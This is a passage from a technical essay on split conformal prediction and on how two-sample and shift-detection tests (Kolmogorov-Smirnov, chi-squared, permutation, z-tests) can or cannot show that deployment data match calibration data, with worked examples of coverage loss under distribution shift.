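# Two-sample and shift-detection tests as evidence that deployment matches calibration

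## What a calibration guarantee assumes about deployment

A two-sample test is a procedure for judging whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. A shift-detection test does the same for data that keep arriving. Developers of machine-learning systems use both to support guarantees computed before release. A developer might show on held-out, labelled cases that a system's error rate stays below 10%, then deploy it on unlabelled ones. That bound applies to the new cases only if they resemble the old ones. So the developer compares the two sets of data, finds no statistically significant difference, and concludes that the guarantee holds.

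The *calibration distribution* is the distribution that produced the held-out data the developer used to compute the guarantee. The *deployment distribution* is the distribution of cases the system receives in the use that the claim covers. A *shift* is any difference between the two.

### Split conformal prediction

Many guarantees of this kind come from conformal prediction, which replaces a model's single best guess with a set of candidate answers and bounds the probability that the set misses the true one. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace it to work by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and others in the late 1990s. Split conformal prediction, the version practitioners use most, has four steps.

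1. Train the model on one body of data and fix a *score*, a number that measures how badly a prediction fits its true outcome. For numerical predictions a common choice is the absolute error.
2. Hold out n further labelled cases and compute the score of each. This step needs the true outcomes.
3. Choose a tolerable failure rate α, sort the scores, and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold (the brackets mean rounding up).
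4. For a new case, output every candidate answer whose score would not exceed the threshold.

*Coverage* is the probability that a new case's score falls at or below the threshold, and one minus coverage is the failure rate. By the theorem, coverage is at least 1−α for any model, any data distribution and any n, provided the new case and the held-out cases satisfy a symmetry condition, which the example below illustrates. The guarantee still holds for a bad model, but its sets are large and uninformative.

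Suppose a model estimates how many minutes a support ticket will take to resolve. The developer holds out 19 tickets and sets α = 0.1. Since (19+1) × 0.9 = 18, the threshold is the 18th smallest error, which is the second largest. If the two largest errors are 19 and 31 minutes, the threshold is 19 minutes, and a ticket estimated at 40 minutes gets an interval of 21 to 59 minutes.

To prove this, we rank the new ticket's error together with the other 19. If nothing distinguishes the new ticket from the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks (ignoring ties). It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two ranks, which happens with probability 2/20, or 10%. The argument uses no facts about tickets or the model, so the guarantee depends entirely on the assumption that nothing distinguishes the new ticket from the old ones.

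The number of calibration cases, n, limits how low a failure rate a developer can claim. With 19 cases, no finite threshold can support a failure rate below 1/20. When the target failure rate α is smaller than 1/(n+1), the procedure in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) sets the threshold to infinity, so the output includes every possible answer.

The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so coverage with the actual set can be higher or lower. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent draws from one continuous distribution, coverage given the calibration set follows a Beta distribution. When (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number, this distribution has mean 1−α and variance α(1−α)/(n+2). For α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points with 19 cases and just under one point with 999. Coverage of 85% after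 calibration on 19 cases can therefore occur without any shift.

When the score is just pass or fail, a conformal guarantee does not bound the probability of failure. The guarantee is about the prediction set, and a set that contains both "pass" and "fail" is always correct. A procedure that outputs this set often enough therefore satisfies the guarantee whatever the failure probability is. Coppola and Mazo (2025) show this in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* and find that several papers on the safety of control systems misread the guarantee as such a bound. They recommend an ordinary confidence interval for a proportion instead. That interval assumes independent draws from a single distribution, so using it still leaves open whether deployment matches calibration.

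### Exchangeable, identically distributed, or close

*Exchangeability* is the formal version of "nothing distinguishes the new case". It means that reordering the calibration and deployment cases does not change their joint distribution. "Deployment matches calibration" can mean that the cases are exchangeable, that each deployment case has the same distribution as each calibration case, or only that the two distributions differ by at most a stated amount. People conflate these meanings, but the theorem above needs exchangeability.

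Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, calls them the main special case of exchangeability. But exchangeable cases need not be independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two binary variables that take the values (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each, and (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each. The variables usually take different values, so they are dependent, but swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

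Data can be identically distributed without being exchangeable, and then the guarantee can fail badly. Suppose a developer calibrates on 19 moments from one video and deploys on a moment from another, with both videos drawn at random from the same large collection. Suppose also, as an extreme case, that all moments within a video have the same score, because some videos are harder than others. The threshold is then the first video's score, and the new moment falls below it only if the second video is easier. Coverage is therefore 50% instead of 90%, even though each score, taken alone, has the same distribution.

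Real data have milder versions of this. In *Conformal Coverage Guarantees for Any Video Temporal Grounder*, Mohamed, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026) calibrate models that locate the stretch of a video matching a text query. In QVHighlights, one of their benchmarks, each source video supplies an average of about 3.3 queries. They prove that dependence between a test moment and calibration moments from the same video lowers the guaranteed coverage by an amount that shrinks to zero as the dependence does.

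The scores must also be exchangeable, so the whole procedure must treat old and new cases alike. If a developer compares two models on the calibration set, keeps the one with the smaller error and then calibrates it on the same set, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the data are exchangeable.

The last reading, closeness, is the realistic one, since hardly anyone believes that a live deployment has exactly the same distribution as a held-out set. It requires a *margin*, which is the largest acceptable difference under a stated distance. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) gives guarantees of this weaker form, with coverage of at least 1−α minus a slack term, and *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) expresses the loss in coverage using distances between score distributions.

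Suppose the calibration scores follow a normal distribution, and the calibration set is large enough that the threshold sits almost exactly at the 90th percentile, 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. If every score in deployment is 0.2 standard deviations higher, the threshold is only 1.08 standard deviations above the new mean, and coverage drops to 86.0%. The failure rate rises from 10% to 14.0%, a 40% increase, even though the shift would be hard to see in a plot of the two distributions.

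### What can change

A case consists of an input and an outcome, and the standard names for shifts record which part of their relation stays fixed.

In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes while the distribution of outcomes given each input stays the same. An example is a model calibrated on short household clips and then used on long outdoor videos, provided the rule for what counts as a correct answer is unchanged. Mohamed and colleagues compared two video datasets by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution functions. The distance was about 0.6 for the length of the interval that the model predicts, but about 0.15 for a score that divides the error by that length. A large change in inputs can thus mostly disappear from the scores, or, with a worse choice of score, change them just as much. The comparison shows that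 the inputs differ, but not whether the outcomes given the inputs differ too.

Conversely, under *label shift*, the mix of outcomes changes while the inputs that go with each outcome stay the same. For one model in the same study, with a 90% target, coverage was 93.5% on queries with one matching stretch of video and 77.3% on queries with several. If deployment had equal numbers of each kind and nothing else changed, coverage would average about 85%. The guarantee applies to average coverage across all queries, so a change in the mix can break it even when the model performs as before on each kind.

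*Concept shift* is a change in outcomes given inputs. Suppose a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14. Customers keep asking its chatbot the same questions, but answers that were right during calibration are now wrong. The distribution of inputs hasn't changed, so no comparison of inputs can reveal the problem, however much data it uses.

Updating the model fits none of these definitions. The questions and correct answers may stay the same, but the developer has replaced the function that produces the scores, and the old threshold was calibrated on scores from the old function.

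### The vocabulary of testing

A hypothesis test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a statement that the analyst provisionally assumes and may reject based on the data. Developers normally use an *equality test* here, a two-sample test whose null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical. The analyst picks a statistic that measures how much the samples differ, then calculates the *p-value*, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a level fixed in advance, often 0.05. A p-value of 0.3 does not mean that the distributions are identical with probability 0.3, because the analyst calculates it by assuming that they are identical.

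Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a *type I error*, and the test's level caps how often this happens. Failing to reject a false null hypothesis is a *type II error*. *Power* is the probability that the test rejects when a stated alternative is true, so it equals one minus the type II error rate for that alternative. Power depends on the alternative: with the same sample sizes, a test could have power 0.99 against a shift of one standard deviation but only 0.2 against a much smaller shift, and so would miss the smaller shift four times out of five.

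Conformal prediction is itself a hypothesis test. For a new case with a known outcome, the p-value is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score, divided by n+1, where n is the number of calibration scores. This p-value is valid for the null hypothesis that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases. If the new ticket's error is larger than all 19 calibration errors, its p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the prediction set is exactly the set of answers whose p-value exceeds α. *WATCH* (2025), a method for monitoring AI systems after release, also uses exchangeability as the null hypothesis and treats an extreme p-value as evidence of a shift. Whether an unremarkable p-value is evidence of no shift is a separate question.

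### How authors state the condition

Papers that propose conformal guarantees generally state their assumptions. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026), which proposes a certificate for AI agents, is a good recent example. The method puts the same question to a system ten times, groups equivalent answers and ranks the groups by frequency. The score of a calibration item is the rank of the first acceptable answer, so a score of 1 means the most frequent answer was acceptable. Conformal calibration then determines how far down the ranking the prediction set must reach. If this threshold is beyond the last answer the system produced, the set carries a flag warning that the right answer may be missing. The certificate also reports a "reliability level", an estimate of how often the most frequent answer is acceptable.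 This was 94.6% for GPT-4.1 on a benchmark of school mathematics and 66.5% for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

The guarantee assumes only that the calibration items are exchangeable with the test item, and it holds whatever errors the system makes. Mouzouni says that random splits of a fixed dataset satisfy this assumption, but that it can fail if someone picked the benchmark items to emphasize hard cases, if the developer updates the agent between calibration and deployment, or if an adversary chooses the queries after seeing the calibration set. The paper places the adversary case outside its threat model. After an update, the developer can recalibrate on fresh data. For a mild covariate shift, the developer can reweight the calibration scores by how much more likely each input is in deployment than in calibration, a ratio the developer has to know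 or estimate.

The experiments split each benchmark at random into calibration and test halves. On the school mathematics benchmark, for example, with 500 items in each half and a target of 90%, coverage was 95.6%. This is sound evidence that the procedure works when its assumption is true, but it cannot show that a company's customers ask questions like those in the benchmark, because the random split is what makes the two halves match.

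Sometimes the deployed system creates the shift itself. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, calibrate a rule for when a controller should hand over to a safer backup. They acknowledge that the calibrated rule hands over at different moments from the rule in use during data collection, so the system visits different states and exchangeability may fail. They therefore certify the system a second time, running the final controller from starting states drawn from the deployment distribution and computing a new guarantee on those runs. Where a developer can do that, it is better than any argument that the old data were similar enough. The method requires access to the deployment distribution and a way to tell whether each run was safe.

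### The argument from a test that found no difference

Many developers lack the labelled deployment data they would need to recalibrate, so they can only test for a shift. Mohamed and colleagues ran such a test on benchmark data after one of their models reached coverage of 0.879 on QVHighlights, below the target of 0.90. To check whether the calibration and test pools differed, they compared the score distributions with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, shuffling whole videos to preserve the dependence within each. Across two models and two scores, the p-values ranged from 0.08 to 0.52. They concluded that the results were consistent with "genuinely exchangeable splits" and looked for the cause of the shortfall in the model's poor coverage of long events and of queries with several matches.

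They were more careful than most, because they tested the scores directly and checked that the same test rejects when they inject a shift. But their description of that check omits the size of the shift, so a reader cannot tell whether the test would have detected one just large enough to reduce coverage by two points.

Written out in full for a deployment, the argument runs as follows.

1. *The deployment sample represents the deployment that the claim covers.* It may come from a pilot, a single customer or the first week of use.
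2. *The quantities that the developer tested contain everything that coverage depends on.* Coverage depends on scores, scores need true outcomes, and developers without labels usually test inputs.
3. *The test would probably have caught a shift large enough to matter.* With small samples or an ill-suited statistic, its power against such a shift may be low.
4. *The test did not reject.* A developer who ran several tests may have reported only the ones that came out this way.
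5. *So the distributions are close enough for the guarantee.* This follows only if the developer has said how close is close enough, since otherwise "large enough to matter" in premise 3 has no definite meaning.

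## How much mismatch the guarantee can bear

To call deployment "close enough" to calibration, a developer needs a distance between the two distributions and a bound on the coverage lost at that distance. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023) compares 118 ways to measure how similar two datasets are. Far fewer come with a bound on coverage, and those bounds differ widely in how much loss they allow.

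### From distance to lost coverage

For a fixed threshold t, let F(t) be the probability that a calibration score is at most t, and G(t) the same probability for a deployment score. These are the coverages before and after the shift, so the shift reduces coverage by F(t) − G(t). We can bound this loss in three steps.

1. The loss at t is at most the largest gap between F and G at any threshold, which is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the score distributions.
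2. That distance looks only at events of the form "the score is at most t". The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, so it is at least as large.
3. The input and the outcome together determine the score, so every event about the score is also an event about the whole case. The total variation distance between the distributions of whole cases is therefore at least as large as the one between scores.

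In short:

coverage loss ≤ KS(scores) ≤ TV(scores) ≤ TV(whole cases)

The total variation distance between inputs alone is at most the distance between whole cases (inputs with their labels), and it is not an upper bound on the loss of coverage. The two distances are equal under covariate shift, but under concept shift the input distance can be zero even when every prediction fails.

In the previous section's example, standard normal scores rise by 0.2 and coverage falls from 90% to 86.0%. The gap between F and G is widest at 0.1, where F is 54.0% and G is 46.0%, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 0.080. The total variation distance is also 0.080, because the two bell curves cross only once, at 0.1. A developer who knew only this distance could guarantee only 82% coverage.

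The bound is twice the actual loss because it has to hold for every threshold. A developer who aimed for 54% coverage would lose the full 8 points. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) makes the same point about the gap between coverage on one kind of input and coverage overall. With a large calibration set, the largest gap over all target levels equals the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. A tighter bound requires knowing where the distributions differ as well as by how much.

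In practice the threshold is random because it comes from a finite calibration set. The inequality holds at each possible threshold, so it also holds on average. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* gives the resulting theorem that coverage is at least 1−α minus the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance if the scores are independent and continuous and the calibration scores share one distribution. Mohamed and colleagues measured a distance of about 0.15 between two video datasets, which by this bound would allow coverage to fall from 90% to 75%.

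By the same inequality, coverage can collapse only if the score distributions are far apart. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of the COVID-19 period, reports distances between 0.68 and 0.96 for the tasks with catastrophic failures.

### When the cases are not independent

This bound compares the distribution of one calibration score with that of one deployment score, so it does not account for dependence between cases. In the earlier example, the 19 calibration moments came from one video and the new moment came from another. Coverage was only 50%, even though the distance between these distributions was zero.

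Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound that covers such data. The bound treats the calibration scores and the new score as one sequence. For each of the n calibration scores, it uses the total variation distance between the joint distribution of the sequence and the joint distribution after that score is swapped with the new one. The coverage loss is at most the sum of these n distances, divided by n+1. If the data are exchangeable, no swap changes the distribution, and the bound on the loss is zero. In the video example, each swap moves the one odd score from the end of the sequence to an earlier position, which is always detectable. Every distance is then 1, and the theorem correctly gives no coverage guarantee.

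For independent data, Barber and colleagues show that each swap distance is at most 2d − d², where d is the total variation distance between the two individual scores. The factor of two arises because a swap misplaces two scores. This bound allows a loss of about 15 points in the running case, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov bound is better where independence is plausible.

Coverage can also stay close to its target level when the data are plainly not exchangeable. In one of their examples, the outcomes are coin flips whose probability of heads alternates between 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε. If the sequence is long enough, an analyst could distinguish it from any exchangeable sequence almost with certainty. But the distributions of any two flips differ by at most 2ε in total variation, so coverage falls by at most 4ε, or 4 percentage points when ε is 0.01.

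In their experiment on Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target covered 85.2% of outcomes in the original order and 89.9% after a random shuffle. Shuffling removes only the drift, so the drift accounts for the shortfall. Giving more weight to recent cases, with weights fixed in advance, brought coverage back to 89.0% but made the intervals about 7% wider.

### Bounds in other distances

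Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, call total variation impractical to estimate from samples without densities. They instead use the *Wasserstein distance*, the least average distance scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the running case it is 0.2, since every score moves by 0.2.

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, use a known inequality to show that the loss is at most √(2LW), where W is the Wasserstein distance and L is the highest value of the calibration density. Here L is about 0.40, so the bound permits a loss of 40 points. The bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because it allows for shifts that concentrate all the movement around a single threshold.

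Correia and Louizos bound the average loss over all target levels from 0 to 100%, which gives a smaller number. Their bound is L times W, or 8.0 points here, and the true average is 5.6 points. But a developer who has promised 90% needs a bound at that level, where the loss can exceed the average.

An *f-divergence* averages a convex function of the ratio between two densities. The best known is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which uses the logarithm of the ratio. Reducing each case to a yes-or-no answer, such as whether its score is below the threshold, cannot increase an f-divergence. The worst possible coverage is therefore the smallest c for which a coin that lands heads with probability c is within the stated divergence of one that lands heads with probability 0.9. In the running case, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.02 and c is 83.5%, a somewhat tighter bound than total variation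 gives. *When Environments Shift* (2026), on safe planning, uses bounds of this type, with total variation as a special case in which the worst coverage is the original coverage minus the distance.

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) gives the sharpest result for the running case. Its shift model allows every score to move by up to ε and a fraction ρ of cases to change arbitrarily. The worst coverage at threshold t is then exactly F(t − ε) − ρ. With ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0, this is 86.0%, which is the true coverage.

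| Distance, in the running case | Value | Loss permitted at a 90% target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lévy-Prokhorov | ε = 0.2, ρ = 0 | 4.0 points (the actual loss) |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.02 | 6.5 points |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.080 | 8.0 points |
| Total variation, direct bound | 0.080 | 8.0 points |
| Total variation, swapping theorem | 0.080 | about 15 points |
| Wasserstein | 0.2 | 40 points |

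The Lévy-Prokhorov bound does best because ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0 nearly describe the shift. A developer who can defend those numbers restores 90% coverage by raising the threshold from 1.28 to 1.48. One who can defend only a total variation distance of 0.080 must guard against every shift of that size by raising it to the 98.0% quantile, 2.05. If the score is an absolute error, the half-width of the prediction interval equals the threshold, so a less specific claim about the shift produces wider intervals. This comparison doesn't address whether a developer can establish any of these numbers from samples.

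### Rare failures

All the total variation bounds above add the distance to the target failure rate. A distance of 0.02 adds 2 percentage points, which may be tolerable when the target is 10%. When the target is 0.1%, as it might be for a system whose failures are dangerous, the same distance permits a failure rate of 2.1%, which is 21 times the target.

This can happen, for example, when a support chatbot starts to get questions in a language missing from the calibration set and fails on all of them. If these questions replace 2% of the calibration distribution, all of it cases the chatbot handled successfully, the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2.1%, even though the other 98% of cases are unchanged.

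To keep failures below twice the target, the developer needs a total variation distance of at most 0.001. More generally, the margin has to be of the same order as the failure rate. A more cautious threshold doesn't remove this requirement. Aolaritei and colleagues note that once ρ reaches the tolerated failure rate, the worst-case threshold is the largest possible score, so the prediction set includes everything.

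Ordinary shifts usually do much less damage than the worst case, but like the worst case, they increase failures by a larger proportion when the target failure rate is low. With a 0.1% target, the running example's shift of 0.2 raises the failure rate to about 0.19%. Coverage falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but failures nearly double, whereas at the 10% target they rose by 40%.

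A stronger assumption avoids the additive penalty. Barber and colleagues consider independent calibration data that come from the deployment distribution except for a fraction ε of arbitrary contamination. The failure rate is then at most α/(1−ε), so 2% contamination raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.102%. Equivalently, no event can be more than 1/(1−ε) times as probable in deployment as in calibration. The assumption allows arbitrary contamination in the calibration set, but not new kinds of case in deployment. The chatbot example violates it however rare the new language is, because questions in that language had probability zero in calibration.

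A developer with a very low target therefore has to argue about ratios. For example, if no kind of case is more than twice as common in deployment as in calibration, the failure rate would be at most twice the target.

### Why a small MMD is not enough

Many two-sample tests use the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). For a given class of smooth functions, it is the largest difference between any function's average in calibration and its average in deployment. A *kernel*, a formula for how similar two points are, determines the class. If the MMD is small, every function in the class has nearly the same average in calibration and deployment.

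Coverage is also an average, but of a function that equals 1 when the score is at or below the threshold and 0 when it is above. The usual kernels produce classes of continuous functions, which exclude this one because it jumps at the threshold. So the MMD does not directly constrain coverage.

Suppose 95% of calibration cases have score 1 and the rest score 5, with a 90% target and a large calibration set. The threshold is then 1 and coverage is 95%. If the scores of 1 become 1.002 in deployment, coverage falls to zero, yet the MMD between the two score distributions is only about 0.002 with a Gaussian kernel of width 1. In the running case, where coverage falls by only 4 points, the same kernel gives an MMD of about 0.088, more than forty times as large.

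Real scores may not pile up on a single value, and if their density is bounded, a tiny movement can carry only a few of them across the threshold, which is why the bound of Xu and colleagues includes L. But developers without labels compute the MMD on inputs, where a bounded density doesn't help. Suppose calibration inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 1,000 equal cells. The system fails whenever the input lies in the last tenth of its cell, which is 10% of the time. If deployment inputs all come from those last tenths, the failure rate is 100%. Yet turning one distribution into the other requires moving each input by less than 0.001, so with the same kernel the MMD is below 0.001.

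A small MMD would bound coverage if the failure probability were a smooth function of the tested inputs, in the sense the kernel requires, and if the distribution of outcomes given inputs had not changed. A developer can argue for both conditions, but the MMD provides no evidence for either.

### Large shifts that leave coverage intact

The guarantee holds if the distributions are equal and the cases are independent. It can also hold when the distributions differ, and the simplest example is a downward shift in scores. If scores in the running example fall by 0.2 instead of rising, every distance in the table stays the same, but coverage increases to 93.1%.

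The effect of a shift on coverage also depends on where the shift occurs. Xu and colleagues start from calibration scores that are uniform between 0 and 1. In one deployment distribution, the top tenth of the scores is squeezed into the interval from 0.9 to 0.95. The total variation distance is 0.05, but coverage at the 90% threshold doesn't change. In a second distribution, the distance is 0.04 and coverage at the same threshold rises by 4 points.

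Total variation can reach its maximum of 1 even when coverage barely changes. In an example from *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, the calibration scores sit at m evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, while the deployment score is uniform on that interval. The deployment score has zero probability of hitting any of those points, so the total variation is 1. If the threshold is raised slightly, coverage is still at least 90% minus 3/(2m), a loss of at most 0.15 percentage points for m = 1,000. Something similar would happen if a developer rounded the calibration scores to three decimals but didn't round the deployment scores.

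Shifts in inputs often have little effect on the guarantee because a good model has already accounted for them. Barber and colleagues give the example of a linear regression in which the inputs follow a time series but the noise in the outcomes stays the same. As the sample grows, the effect of swapping two cases on the model's errors approaches zero, but the effect on the raw data remains clear. A test on the raw data could therefore reject equality even when the guarantee approximately holds.

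*C-GRPO* (2026), which uses conformal thresholds in training language models, calibrates on school mathematics problems with an 88% coverage target and then measures coverage on other benchmarks. Even on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, coverage stayed well above the lower bound from total variation distance. This is weaker evidence of robust thresholds than the paper claims, because a bound that subtracts a large distance from 88% is easy to beat. A developer needs to know how coverage compares with the 88% target, and can check that only with labelled cases from the new domain.

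## How two-sample tests work and what size of shift they miss

When every score rises by 0.2 standard deviations, the failure rate goes from 10% to 14%. Whether a two-sample test detects this shift depends on the statistic, the number of cases and how the developer collected them. The simplest tests compare one number per case, such as a score, or one category, such as a topic.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

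The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test works on numbers.

1. Take n scores from calibration and m scores from deployment.
2. For each value t, compute the share of each sample that is at or below t.
3. Let D be the largest absolute difference between the two shares at any t. D estimates the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the two distributions.
4. Reject equality if D exceeds a critical gap, which depends on n, m and the level of the test.

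A small example shows where the critical gap comes from. With four scores in each sample, there are 70 ways to interleave them. If the two distributions are identical and continuous, and the cases are independent, all 70 are equally likely. D depends only on the interleaving. It equals 1 when one sample lies entirely below the other, which happens in 2 of the 70 arrangements, or 2.9%. It is 0.75 or more in 16 of them, or 23%. A test at the 5% level can therefore reject only when the samples separate completely. These counts don't depend on the shape of the distribution, so the same critical gap works for any continuous score.

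For larger samples, a good approximation to the critical gap is c√((n+m)/(nm)), where c = √(−½ ln(α/2)) and α is now the level of the test. At the 5% level, c is 1.358, so the critical gap is about 0.136 for two samples of 200 cases each and about 0.061 for two samples of 1,000 each.

These gaps are large compared with the margins a coverage claim needs. Two samples of 200 can differ by a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.136 and still pass. By the bound in the previous section, a distance of that size would allow coverage to fall from 90% to 76.4%. The distance in the running case is 0.080, so the test will usually miss it with 200 cases a side. With 1,000 a side, the test detects it at least 80% of the time.

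A developer who can tolerate a loss of 2 percentage points needs about 9,200 cases a side to bring the critical gap down to 0.02. Even then, the only general assurance is that the test detects a true distance of 0.02 about half the time, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below the true distance as above it. Bringing the critical gap down to 0.001, the margin derived in the previous section for a failure rate of 0.1%, takes about 3.7 million cases a side.

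The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is also less sensitive at the conformal threshold, here the 90th percentile, than at the median. With 200 cases a side, the gap that arises by chance has a standard deviation of 0.05 at the median and 0.03 at the 90th percentile. The critical gap is 0.136 at both points, so a gap at the threshold has to reach 4.5 standard deviations to be significant. The Anderson-Darling test corrects for this by giving more weight to differences in the tails. Engmann and Cousineau compared the two tests for use on response times and found the Anderson-Darling test more powerful for distributions that differ in location, scale, symmetry or only in their tails.

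### The chi-squared test

The chi-squared test of homogeneity is the usual choice for categorical data. The analyst makes a table of counts with one row per sample and one column per category. If both samples came from the same distribution, the expected count in each cell would be its row total times its column total, divided by the total number of cases. The statistic is the sum over all cells of (observed − expected)²/expected.

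When the expected counts are large, each deviation is approximately normal. Under the null hypothesis, the sum then follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of categories minus one. The critical value is the 95th percentile of that distribution, which is 3.84 for two categories and 16.9 for ten. The approximation is poor when expected counts drop below about five, which is a problem for rare categories.

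Suppose 20 of 200 fresh cases from the calibration distribution score above the threshold, and 28 of 200 deployment cases do, which exactly matches the running case's failure rates of 10% and 14%. The expected counts are 24 failures and 176 successes in each sample, so the statistic is 2 × 16/24 + 2 × 16/176, or about 1.5. This is far below 3.84, with a p-value of 0.22. The observed failure rate is 40% higher in deployment, but the difference is not statistically significant.

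*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), a comparison of shift detectors on image data, applies this test to the classes a model predicts. A developer could do the same with topics or languages. None of these tests needs true outcomes, but a change in predicted classes, topics or languages has no fixed relation to the failure rate.

### The permutation test

Both tests above get their critical values from a formula. A permutation test computes them from the data and works with any statistic.

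1. Compute the statistic on the real samples.
2. Pool all the cases, shuffle them, and split them again into groups of the original sizes.
3. Recompute the statistic on the shuffled groups. Repeat B times, and let T be the number of shuffles in which the statistic is at least as extreme as the real one.
4. The p-value is (T+1)/(B+1).

If the two distributions are identical and the cases are independent, the real split is equivalent to one more random split, so the ranking argument behind the conformal guarantee applies and the p-value has the same form as a conformal p-value. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022) point out in *AutoML Two-Sample Test* that adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator is necessary to control false alarms. Otherwise, an analyst who shuffled 99 times and saw nothing as extreme would report a p-value of zero instead of 0.01.

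A permutation test controls the false-alarm rate at any sample size, even when scores are tied. Ties matter for methods such as Mouzouni's certificate for AI agents, where the score is a rank and most cases share a few values. The standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov formula gives p-values that are too large when there are ties. It does the same in small samples, and *A New ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic* (2020) reports substantial gains in power from replacing the usual approximate p-values. But permutation still can't reliably detect a small shift from a small sample. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) proves a power guarantee for the permutation version of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that is similar to the guarantee for the classical version.

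### What the 5% level promises

The level limits false alarms but not missed shifts. A procedure that rejects at random 5% of the time, regardless of the data, has a level of 5%, but it misses a shift of any size 95% of the time.

None of the tests here can give the probability that two samples share a distribution, because that probability also depends on how likely a shift was before anyone saw the data. *Distribution shift* (Wong, 2022), a set of university lecture notes, nonetheless introduces two-sample tests as a way to find it.

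### Power in the running case

To find out what a test would miss, the developer has to specify a shift and compute the test's power to detect it. This example assumes that the scores are normal with a known standard deviation of 1 and that the developer can observe them, which requires true outcomes for the deployment sample. A two-sided z-test suits a shift in the average score well. It divides the difference between the two sample averages by its standard error and rejects if the result is beyond ±1.96.

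With 100 cases a side, the standard error is √(2/100), or 0.141, so the true difference of 0.2 is 1.41 standard errors. The test statistic therefore has a mean of 1.41 and a standard deviation of 1, and this developer will see a significant difference (a statistic above 1.96) only 29% of the time. A different statistic won't help much. Among tests that only compare the two samples and treat upward and downward shifts alike, none has more power against this shift than the z-test.

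The number of cases needed per side for a given power is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²/d²

where d is the shift in standard deviations, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5%, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. With d = 0.2 this comes to 393, the figure that *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives for a small effect. Halving the shift quadruples the number.

| Cases per side | Critical Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap | Power of the z-test, shift of 0.2 |
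| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.192 | 29% |
| 200 | 0.136 | 52% |
| 393 | 0.097 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | over 99.9% |

The z-test needs fewer cases than the others because it uses every score and compares averages, which are what this shift changes. If the developer records only whether each case failed and applies the chi-squared test, reaching 80% power takes more than 1,000 cases in each sample. But the z-test is useless against a shift that changes the spread of the scores but not their average, and such a shift can raise the failure rate just as much.

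Developers often have plenty of calibration data but little deployment data. Extra calibration cases help only up to a point. With 10,000 calibration cases, the z-test still needs about 200 deployment cases for 80% power, and with an unlimited number it needs 197. When deployment data are scarce, a one-sided test, which detects only rising scores, also helps a little. With 100 calibration cases and 100 deployment cases, it raises the power from 29% to 41%.

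*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* advises psychologists to decide first which effects would matter and then to collect enough data to detect them. For a coverage claim, the tolerated failure rate determines which shifts matter. If the developer promised a 10% failure rate and can accept 12%, the smallest shift in scores that matters is about 0.107 standard deviations, and detecting it with 80% power takes roughly 1,400 cases in each sample. A developer who tests inputs must assume something about how inputs affect scores to do this calculation.

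### Rare new kinds of case

A uniform rise in all scores is fairly easy to detect, since every case carries some evidence of it. A shift is harder to detect when most of the deployment looks like calibration and a small part is new. Suppose 1% of deployment cases are of a kind absent from calibration, and the system fails on all of them. As with the new language in the previous section, this matters most when the target failure rate is low. A failure rate of 0.1% would rise to 1.1%.

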